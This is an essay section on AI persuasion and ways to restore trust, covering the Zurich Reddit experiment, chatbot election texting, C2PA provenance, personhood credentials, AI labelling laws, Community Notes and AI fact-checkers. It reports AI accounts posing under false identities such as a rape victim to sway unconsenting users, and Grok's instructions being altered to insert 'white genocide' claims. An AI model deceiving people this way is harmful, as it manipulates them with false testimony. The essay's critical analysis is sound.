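Starting in November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView who did not know they were in an experiment. The forum has almost 4 million users, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Users award a "delta" when their view has shifted. The news site The Decoder reports that the team's accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

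The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), analyses 478 posts and compares three versions of the AI. The version given only the post earned a delta 17% of the time. The version also given a guess at the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics earned one 18% of the time, so personal tailoring again added almost nothing. The rate was 9% for a version trained to imitate the forum's successful comments and about 3% for human users.

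That comparison favours the AI, because each of its comments had won a tournament among 16 drafts, while the human average included hasty remarks. But the version with personal details also did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters. A bigger problem is that some of the accounts claimed false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Readers who gave weight to such experiences were trusting false testimony, so we can't tell from the results how well the AI's arguments would have done without it.

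The team did not have the users' consent and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. It used a separate AI to extract the personal details from people's posting histories, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators learned of the experiment only after the team had collected its data. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The team later abandoned the study.

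OpenAI had studied the forum without deceiving anyone, by testing its models on a downloaded copy of the discussions. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The harm is like the one Akerlof described, because honest strangers lose readers when readers learn that some strangers are fake.

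Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that the deception makes the study more realistic because malicious users would also lie. That seems right about the speakers but not the audience, because everyone who posted on the forum had asked to hear the other side, which few voters do.

### Getting anyone to listen

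Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. They estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning, but that conventional methods were much easier to use on a large scale. Their chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Newer models are more persuasive once people are listening, but they don't get more people to listen.

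*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites CBS News on a campaign that used chatbots to text voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If one person in ten changed their vote, as in the Canadian and Polish experiments, the long conversations would win 17 to 34 votes. Even if every reply led to a proper conversation, the total would be 170. That could decide a very close race, but it is a small number for such a persuasive chatbot. To judge the chatbots fairly, though, one would need to know how many voters reply to texts from human volunteers.

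Tadepalli also uses the election results to judge whether AI-generated advertisements worked. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on them, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising and is his source for the figure. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, so he reasons that they should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, according to the *Washington Post* article he cites.

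This inference is weak because it has no comparison group. If the advertisements gained Republicans one point, but pollsters misjudged turnout and overstated Republican support by five, Republicans would still have finished four points below their polls. The October polls would also have included anyone the advertisements persuaded in September, so a comparison with the final polls can detect only late changes. And because advertisements with AI-made pictures cannot answer a voter's objections, their failure is weak evidence about chatbots, which can.

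The results make it unlikely that AI advertising produced a huge late swing to the Republicans. To detect an effect of a point or two, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters or districts see the advertisements, then compare how they vote with how the others vote. Tadepalli also cites Poynter, a journalism institute, as saying that campaigns admitted the advertisements were not very effective, but without such a comparison the campaigns were probably guessing.

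Foreign influence operations have also struggled to find an audience. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. That report dates from 2024 and covers only operations that OpenAI caught. We also cannot tell how persuasive a message would have been if nobody read it. Some operations do reach people through a trusted speaker, as when news organisations shared the probable AI video of the Tehran prison.

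Writing more does not reliably win readers' approval either. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans in small online discussion groups and gave some groups AI writing tools. Comments in those groups were longer but attracted more dislikes, and with two of the four tools, participants rated the discussion less informative. Only a tool that suggested ways to start a conversation clearly made replies more likely.

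Simon concludes that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Linch goes further and ranks current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and attracting attention. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. That is reasonable for judging how much AI changes public opinion today, but the lack of visible effects is poor evidence about what happens once someone is listening, which the experiments measured directly.

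### The assistants people already consult

People open an AI assistant themselves, so it doesn't have to compete for their attention. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, mostly for information or practical guidance. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

Suppose that 30,000 of the 100,000 voters ask an assistant about the candidates, and that a slight slant in its answers changes one vote in 200. That would be 150 votes, several times what the long text conversations won, even though the effect per person is a twentieth as large. These figures are invented, and the midterm evidence cannot test them, because a study of advertisements and text messages would not detect such a slant.

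Daily use does give people some record by which to judge an assistant, such as whether its train times were right. As with the newspapers' road closures, though, this is only modest evidence of its reliability on politics, and experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people will not notice political errors unless someone shows them the right answer. A mistake would also be the same for everyone, so if 5,000 residents get the same wrong accident figure from one assistant, they may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

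## Attempts to restore grounds for belief: provenance, crowd ratings and checks that need no trust

An assistant that gave 5,000 residents the same wrong accident figure would do less harm if they had an easy way to discover the error. Engineers, lawmakers and social networks have developed several ways to help people judge what they are told. Some identify who made or published something, others pass on the judgment of people who have already examined it, and a few let people test the claim itself, regardless of who made it.

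### Signed recordings

Provenance is a record of who or what made a piece of content and how people have altered it since. The best-known format for such records, called Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include Adobe, Google, OpenAI and the BBC. Suppose a broadcaster's crew films the councillor taking cash from the road contractor. The system then works as follows:

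1. The camera attaches a few statements to the footage, such as when it was shot and on what device. If an AI system had made the footage, its software would record that here.
2. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every part of the file. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same one.
3. The camera signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number that it never reveals. Anyone can use a matching public key to confirm the signature, but not to forge one.
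4. When an editor trims the clip, the editing software records the change and signs the new version. The broadcaster signs again when it publishes.
5. A viewer's app recalculates the hash, confirms the signatures and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

If all of this succeeds, the viewer knows that nobody has altered the file since the last signature and that it came from a signer on the list. A resident who would trust the bribery video on the broadcaster's own channel can then trust it just as much when an anonymous account posts it, because the signature still identifies the broadcaster as the source.

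The credential does not show that the councillor took a bribe. Actors could have staged the scene, or the contractor might have been repaying a loan. C2PA tells users that provenance cannot show whether content is accurate. It also leaves the creator's name out of the core standard to protect privacy, so a human rights worker who films police violence can remain anonymous. The signature is also unreliable if the device has a flaw. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for one of its cameras, after a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on a picture from another source.

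Anyone can also strip a credential from a file. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with its credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open. C2PA addresses this by adding an invisible watermark, or a fingerprint of the content, that lets an app find the missing record online.

C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust a video without a credential is "Maybe." It depends on how many honest publishers use the system. If nine in ten genuine news videos carried credentials and no fakes did, a missing credential would cut the odds that a video was genuine to a tenth of what they had been. If only one genuine video in twenty carried them, it would cut the odds by 5%. Platforms now remove so many credentials that viewers can probably infer very little from a missing one.

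*In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) objects that a certificate is worthless to people who distrust its issuer. This is right, and Habgood-Coote makes the same point about photographs. Wihbey also argues that many online audiences no longer care whether a video is real. That fits the voters who still believed the scandal but forgave the politicians, but it would weaken every remedy that works by informing people, including the better journalism Wihbey recommends.

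### One person, one account

Content Credentials do not stop a campaigner from sending a council 500 letters under invented names. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a way for people to prove that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a person who does not already have a credential, then puts a secret code on the applicant's phone. When the council invites comments, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that it holds a valid code without disclosing it. The phone also produces the same pseudonym throughout that consultation, so the council can reject a second letter from the same person. Other websites receive different pseudonyms and cannot link them.

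A campaigner who wanted to speak as 500 people would then need to recruit 500 people. If people rented out their credentials for £10 each, the fake crowd would cost £5,000, whereas generating one without credentials takes a few minutes of computing. That would deter a local campaigner but perhaps not a government. If there were three issuers, each person could speak as three people, which is tolerable as long as the number of issuers stays small.

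A personhood credential rules out a single operator behind many accounts, but it does not show whether the account holders are independent of one another. Five hundred real residents can each paste in a letter from the same chatbot, or copy one from a campaign office, and that single source may have misled them all.

It also gives the issuer power. A government could refuse credentials to its critics, and people without documents might be excluded from online discussion. World, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises instead of checking documents, but regulators in Kenya, Spain and Hong Kong have ordered it to stop collecting scans because of privacy concerns.

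### What the law now requires

Lawmakers have mostly asked for a simpler measure, the labelling of AI-generated content. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, companies that supply chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Organisations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

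The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before the deadline, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That date has passed, so all of Article 50 now applies.

The rule on text has a large exception. A campaign need not label an AI-written leaflet if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the reviewer must check the substance, not just the spelling. The exception is reasonable, because an accountable editor is more useful to a reader than an AI label. But someone who picks up an unlabelled leaflet cannot tell whether a person wrote it, a machine wrote it and an editor checked it, or the campaign broke the law. The Act also exempts personal use, such as a private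 individual posting a deepfake they made on social media. Others who break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

California has moved away from visible labels. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and within two months legislators rewrote it through SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) lists as law from 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the Act, which originally covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users, now covers any that the public in California can use. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden one in images, video and audio, with the provider's name, the system's version and the date. They must also supply a free tool for reading it.

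Each company's tool has to recognise only its own system's output, so a viewer who gets a negative result learns only that one company's system probably didn't make the video. An earlier amendment, AB 853, required large platforms to look for provenance data in users' posts from 1 January 2027, and new cameras and phones to offer hidden marks from 2028 (BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*). California's disclosure duties do not extend to text, according to the National Law Review, so neither the leaflets nor the letters to the council would need a mark.

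Both laws will mostly affect companies that intend to obey them, because a propagandist can run a freely downloadable model and remove its marks. Where labels do appear, simply stating that an AI wrote something has so far done little to make it less persuasive.

### Notes that both sides accept

Listeners who know who is speaking may still want to know what other people think of the claim, and Community Notes, on the social network X, offers them a way to find out. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to all users only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

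A simple vote would let the larger camp decide. X's program instead tries to predict every rating, on a scale from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, with the formula

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the overall mean. The rater's intercept, *i*ᵤ, is high for people who like most notes, and the note's intercept, *i*ₙ, is high for notes that most kinds of people like. The last two numbers place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. Under the basic rule, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.4 to appear.

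Suppose someone posts that a lower speed limit halved injuries in the neighbouring town. One note calls the post cyclists' propaganda, while another links to accident records showing that injuries fell by a fifth. The raters are 80 drivers with a viewpoint of +1 and 20 cyclists with a viewpoint of −1. The general mean is 0.3 and each rater's intercept is zero.

| Note | Drivers' average | Cyclists' average | Average of all 100 | Note's viewpoint | Note's intercept |
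|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Propaganda" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Accident records | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

For the first note, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1 for drivers and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.1 for cyclists, which matches their ratings. The insult would win a vote, but most of its support comes from its viewpoint, and its intercept is too low for X to show it. X would show the note about the records instead.

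The real program finds all these numbers without being told who drives and who cycles, by adjusting them until its predictions come close to the actual ratings. It also penalizes large numbers, five times more heavily for intercepts than for viewpoints, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can. X has added other models and safeguards to this core, and it publishes the code and the ratings so that outsiders can rerun the calculation.

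When a note embarrasses cyclists, their approval is better evidence than approval from drivers who enjoy it, just as the engineer who liked driving was more informative when recommending a low limit. But the method measures agreement rather than truth, so a note that repeats a mistake shared by drivers and cyclists will pass, and a correct note on a subject that divides them completely may never appear. In simulations, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues also found that a hostile minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes that it targeted (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025).

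The notes that do appear seem to reduce engagement. In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues followed about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. They compared posts that received a note with a weighted mixture of similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44%. Over a post's whole life, however, the note prevented only about 12% of reposts. Together, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note appeared.

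The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million Community Notes written between 2021 and March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than one in ten. Some of the rest deserved to be rejected, but the required agreement among raters also takes time to reach, and a false claim about an election may do its damage within a day.

### Machines that write notes and check posts

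AI can at least reduce the time it takes to write a note. Since 2025 X has let AI systems propose notes, which must then satisfy the same human raters as notes written by people. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker ran such a system for three months and compared about 1,600 of its notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters with different political viewpoints preferred the AI's notes. *Supernotes* (2024), by Soham De and colleagues, used a language model to combine several volunteers' notes into one. Participants preferred the combined note to the best existing note about three-quarters of the time.

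These results are good, but they measure what raters like. In the persuasion experiments, people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A system trained on helpfulness ratings might therefore get better at sounding balanced and well sourced without becoming more accurate. Human raters could also become a bottleneck if machines proposed notes faster than people could read the sources.

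Many users now ask a chatbot to check a post instead of relying on crowd ratings. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected nearly 1.7 million such requests that X users sent to two AI systems, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025 (*@Grok Is This True?*, 2025). On a sample of posts, the two bots agreed with professional fact-checkers 55% and 58% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only slightly more often, 64% of the time, which shows that many of these posts had no obvious verdict. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' checks made beliefs more accurate. When participants knew that the check came from Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, their response depended on their party.

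People had some reason to care who ran Grok, because a single edit to its instructions changed the answers that a very large number of people received. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, and xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation.

A fact-checker that is usually right can also do harm when it is wrong. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT in *Fact-Checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment* (2024). It correctly labelled most false headlines but was unsure about many true ones. Overall, its checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure. Current models make fewer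 errors, but people still cannot tell which verdicts are wrong.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, readers can check a proof with almost no trust in its author. To use a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes the proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by one of a small set of rules. Unlike the judge of an AI debate, the short program at the core of the checker tests every step, and it does so mechanically. No error can stay hidden, so a proof that passes is equally reliable whether or not its author is honest.

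Checking proofs by computer became important in 2026, when AI systems began to produce proofs of famous conjectures faster than mathematicians could read them. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has accepted it. In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the number of steps needed to get from one corner of a many-dimensional solid to another. Lean accepted this disproof too.

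The Navier–Stokes result led to a quarrel over the origin of its method, which no proof checker could settle. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believed OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work. People can accept the theorem without trusting OpenAI, but to judge where the idea came from they still have to weigh testimony from interested parties.

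Readers must also make sure that the theorem means what they think it means, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Buckmaster and Alpöge later proved that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, and someone who ignored the words "outside force" would think the two results were the same. Reading a statement and its definitions is still far less work than reading the proof. Readers also have to place some trust in the checker's code, though other people can write a second checker and run the same proof through it.

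A town council could do this to a limited extent by publishing its accident records along with the calculation that produced the headline figure, so that any resident could rerun the arithmetic. But the result would only be as reliable as the records, and someone has to decide what counts as an injury.

### Forecasts with a public score

Forecasts allow a different check, because they can be compared with what happens. One common method is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it does not. Suppose an engineer privately thinks there is a 70% chance that road injuries will fall next year. Saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% to impress voters gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and says *p* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected penalty,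 so the expected penalty is lowest when forecasters say what they believe. The method also works for a machine that has no beliefs, since it measures only how well the stated probabilities fit events.

The scores must cover every forecast, or forecasters will advertise their successes and hide the rest. They must also cover enough questions to rule out luck. If a thousand people guessed the answers to ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about one would get them all right. A contest that rewards only the winner also weakens the incentive for honesty, because a reckless forecaster who gets lucky will beat a careful one.

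The forecasting website Metaculus publishes scores of this kind for both people and AI systems. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September, a contest no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

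This is the track record that Goldman wanted novices to have, and even a speaker with no face, degree or reputation can have one. A resident could reasonably give weight to a high-scoring bot's forecast of next year's injuries without knowing how the bot works. The record is weaker evidence about a bot that is trying to persuade voters, because a system that forecasts honestly when it is scored may argue quite differently for a campaign.

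### Why most political claims escape these checks

The leaflet's main claim compares injuries under two speed limits, but the town will adopt only one, so nobody can score a forecast for the other. Forecasts can be tested more fully if similar towns adopt different limits, ideally at random, but the results may still not apply to this town.

Other political claims are too vague to score. "The council is failing drivers" has no clear test for failure, and a campaigner who made it precise would risk being wrong. Questions about a policy's long-term effects can be precise but still be settled too late to help anyone voting now.

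Observation cannot settle what the town ought to do. Even if everybody accepted that the lower limit would prevent three injuries a year and add two minutes to each journey, residents could still disagree about whether that is a good exchange, and about how much children's safety should count against the time of people who drive for a living. A proof checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from certain moral premises, but residents would then dispute the premises. Open argument is probably still the best way to handle such questions, and participants can at least agree on the accident figures first.

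### Who checks the checkers?

Milton's reader asked who would vouch for the licenser, and most of these remedies raise the same question. Someone has to keep C2PA's list of trusted signers, issue the personhood credentials and decide how a forecasting question turned out. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes the problem as a vicious circle for engineers who build AI to remove misinformation. They must know that the AI's method is reliable to know that the posts it removes are false, but they can't establish its reliability without already knowing whether those posts are false.

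According to the paper, expert consensus is unlikely to restore grounds for belief. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed scientific facts that he thinks will never be overturned, for example that the Sun is a star, but political arguments are rarely about facts like these. A system could match every item on the list and still be wrong about a new vaccine.

The paper's own proposal is to let many checkers compete. Newspapers, podcasters, campaign groups and AI systems should be open to challenge from one another, with none as the final judge. Citizens would compare these intermediaries' reports with the conclusions they reach in their own discussions, and revise both. The paper adds that removing a false claim stops rivals from finding out why people believe it, which they need to know to answer it well.

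Competition among checkers helps when each is usually right and their errors are independent. If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors because they rely on the same faulty database, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. If their errors are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 35% of the time. Adding checkers therefore cannot make up for a general lack of reliability, and checkers that use the same AI model may be much less independent than they look.

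The paper also raises a "symmetry problem", in which dishonest intermediaries can copy whatever honest ones do to win trust. It concedes there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and argues that pretending otherwise would be worse.

This circularity seems avoidable, because people can learn some of the answers independently. An engineer can test a fact-checking system on claims that events have since settled, or on sums that anyone can redo, and a newspaper reader can check reported road closures. A dishonest checker can pass such tests too, by being accurate about everything except the subject of its lies. But it has to do a great deal of honest work first, and it loses the benefit of that work if a rival exposes the lie.

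Tests that people can run themselves are also the best hope of reaching someone in an echo chamber, who will dismiss any outside fact-checker's verdict. For example, they can drive to the end of a road to see whether it is open, without taking anyone's word for it.
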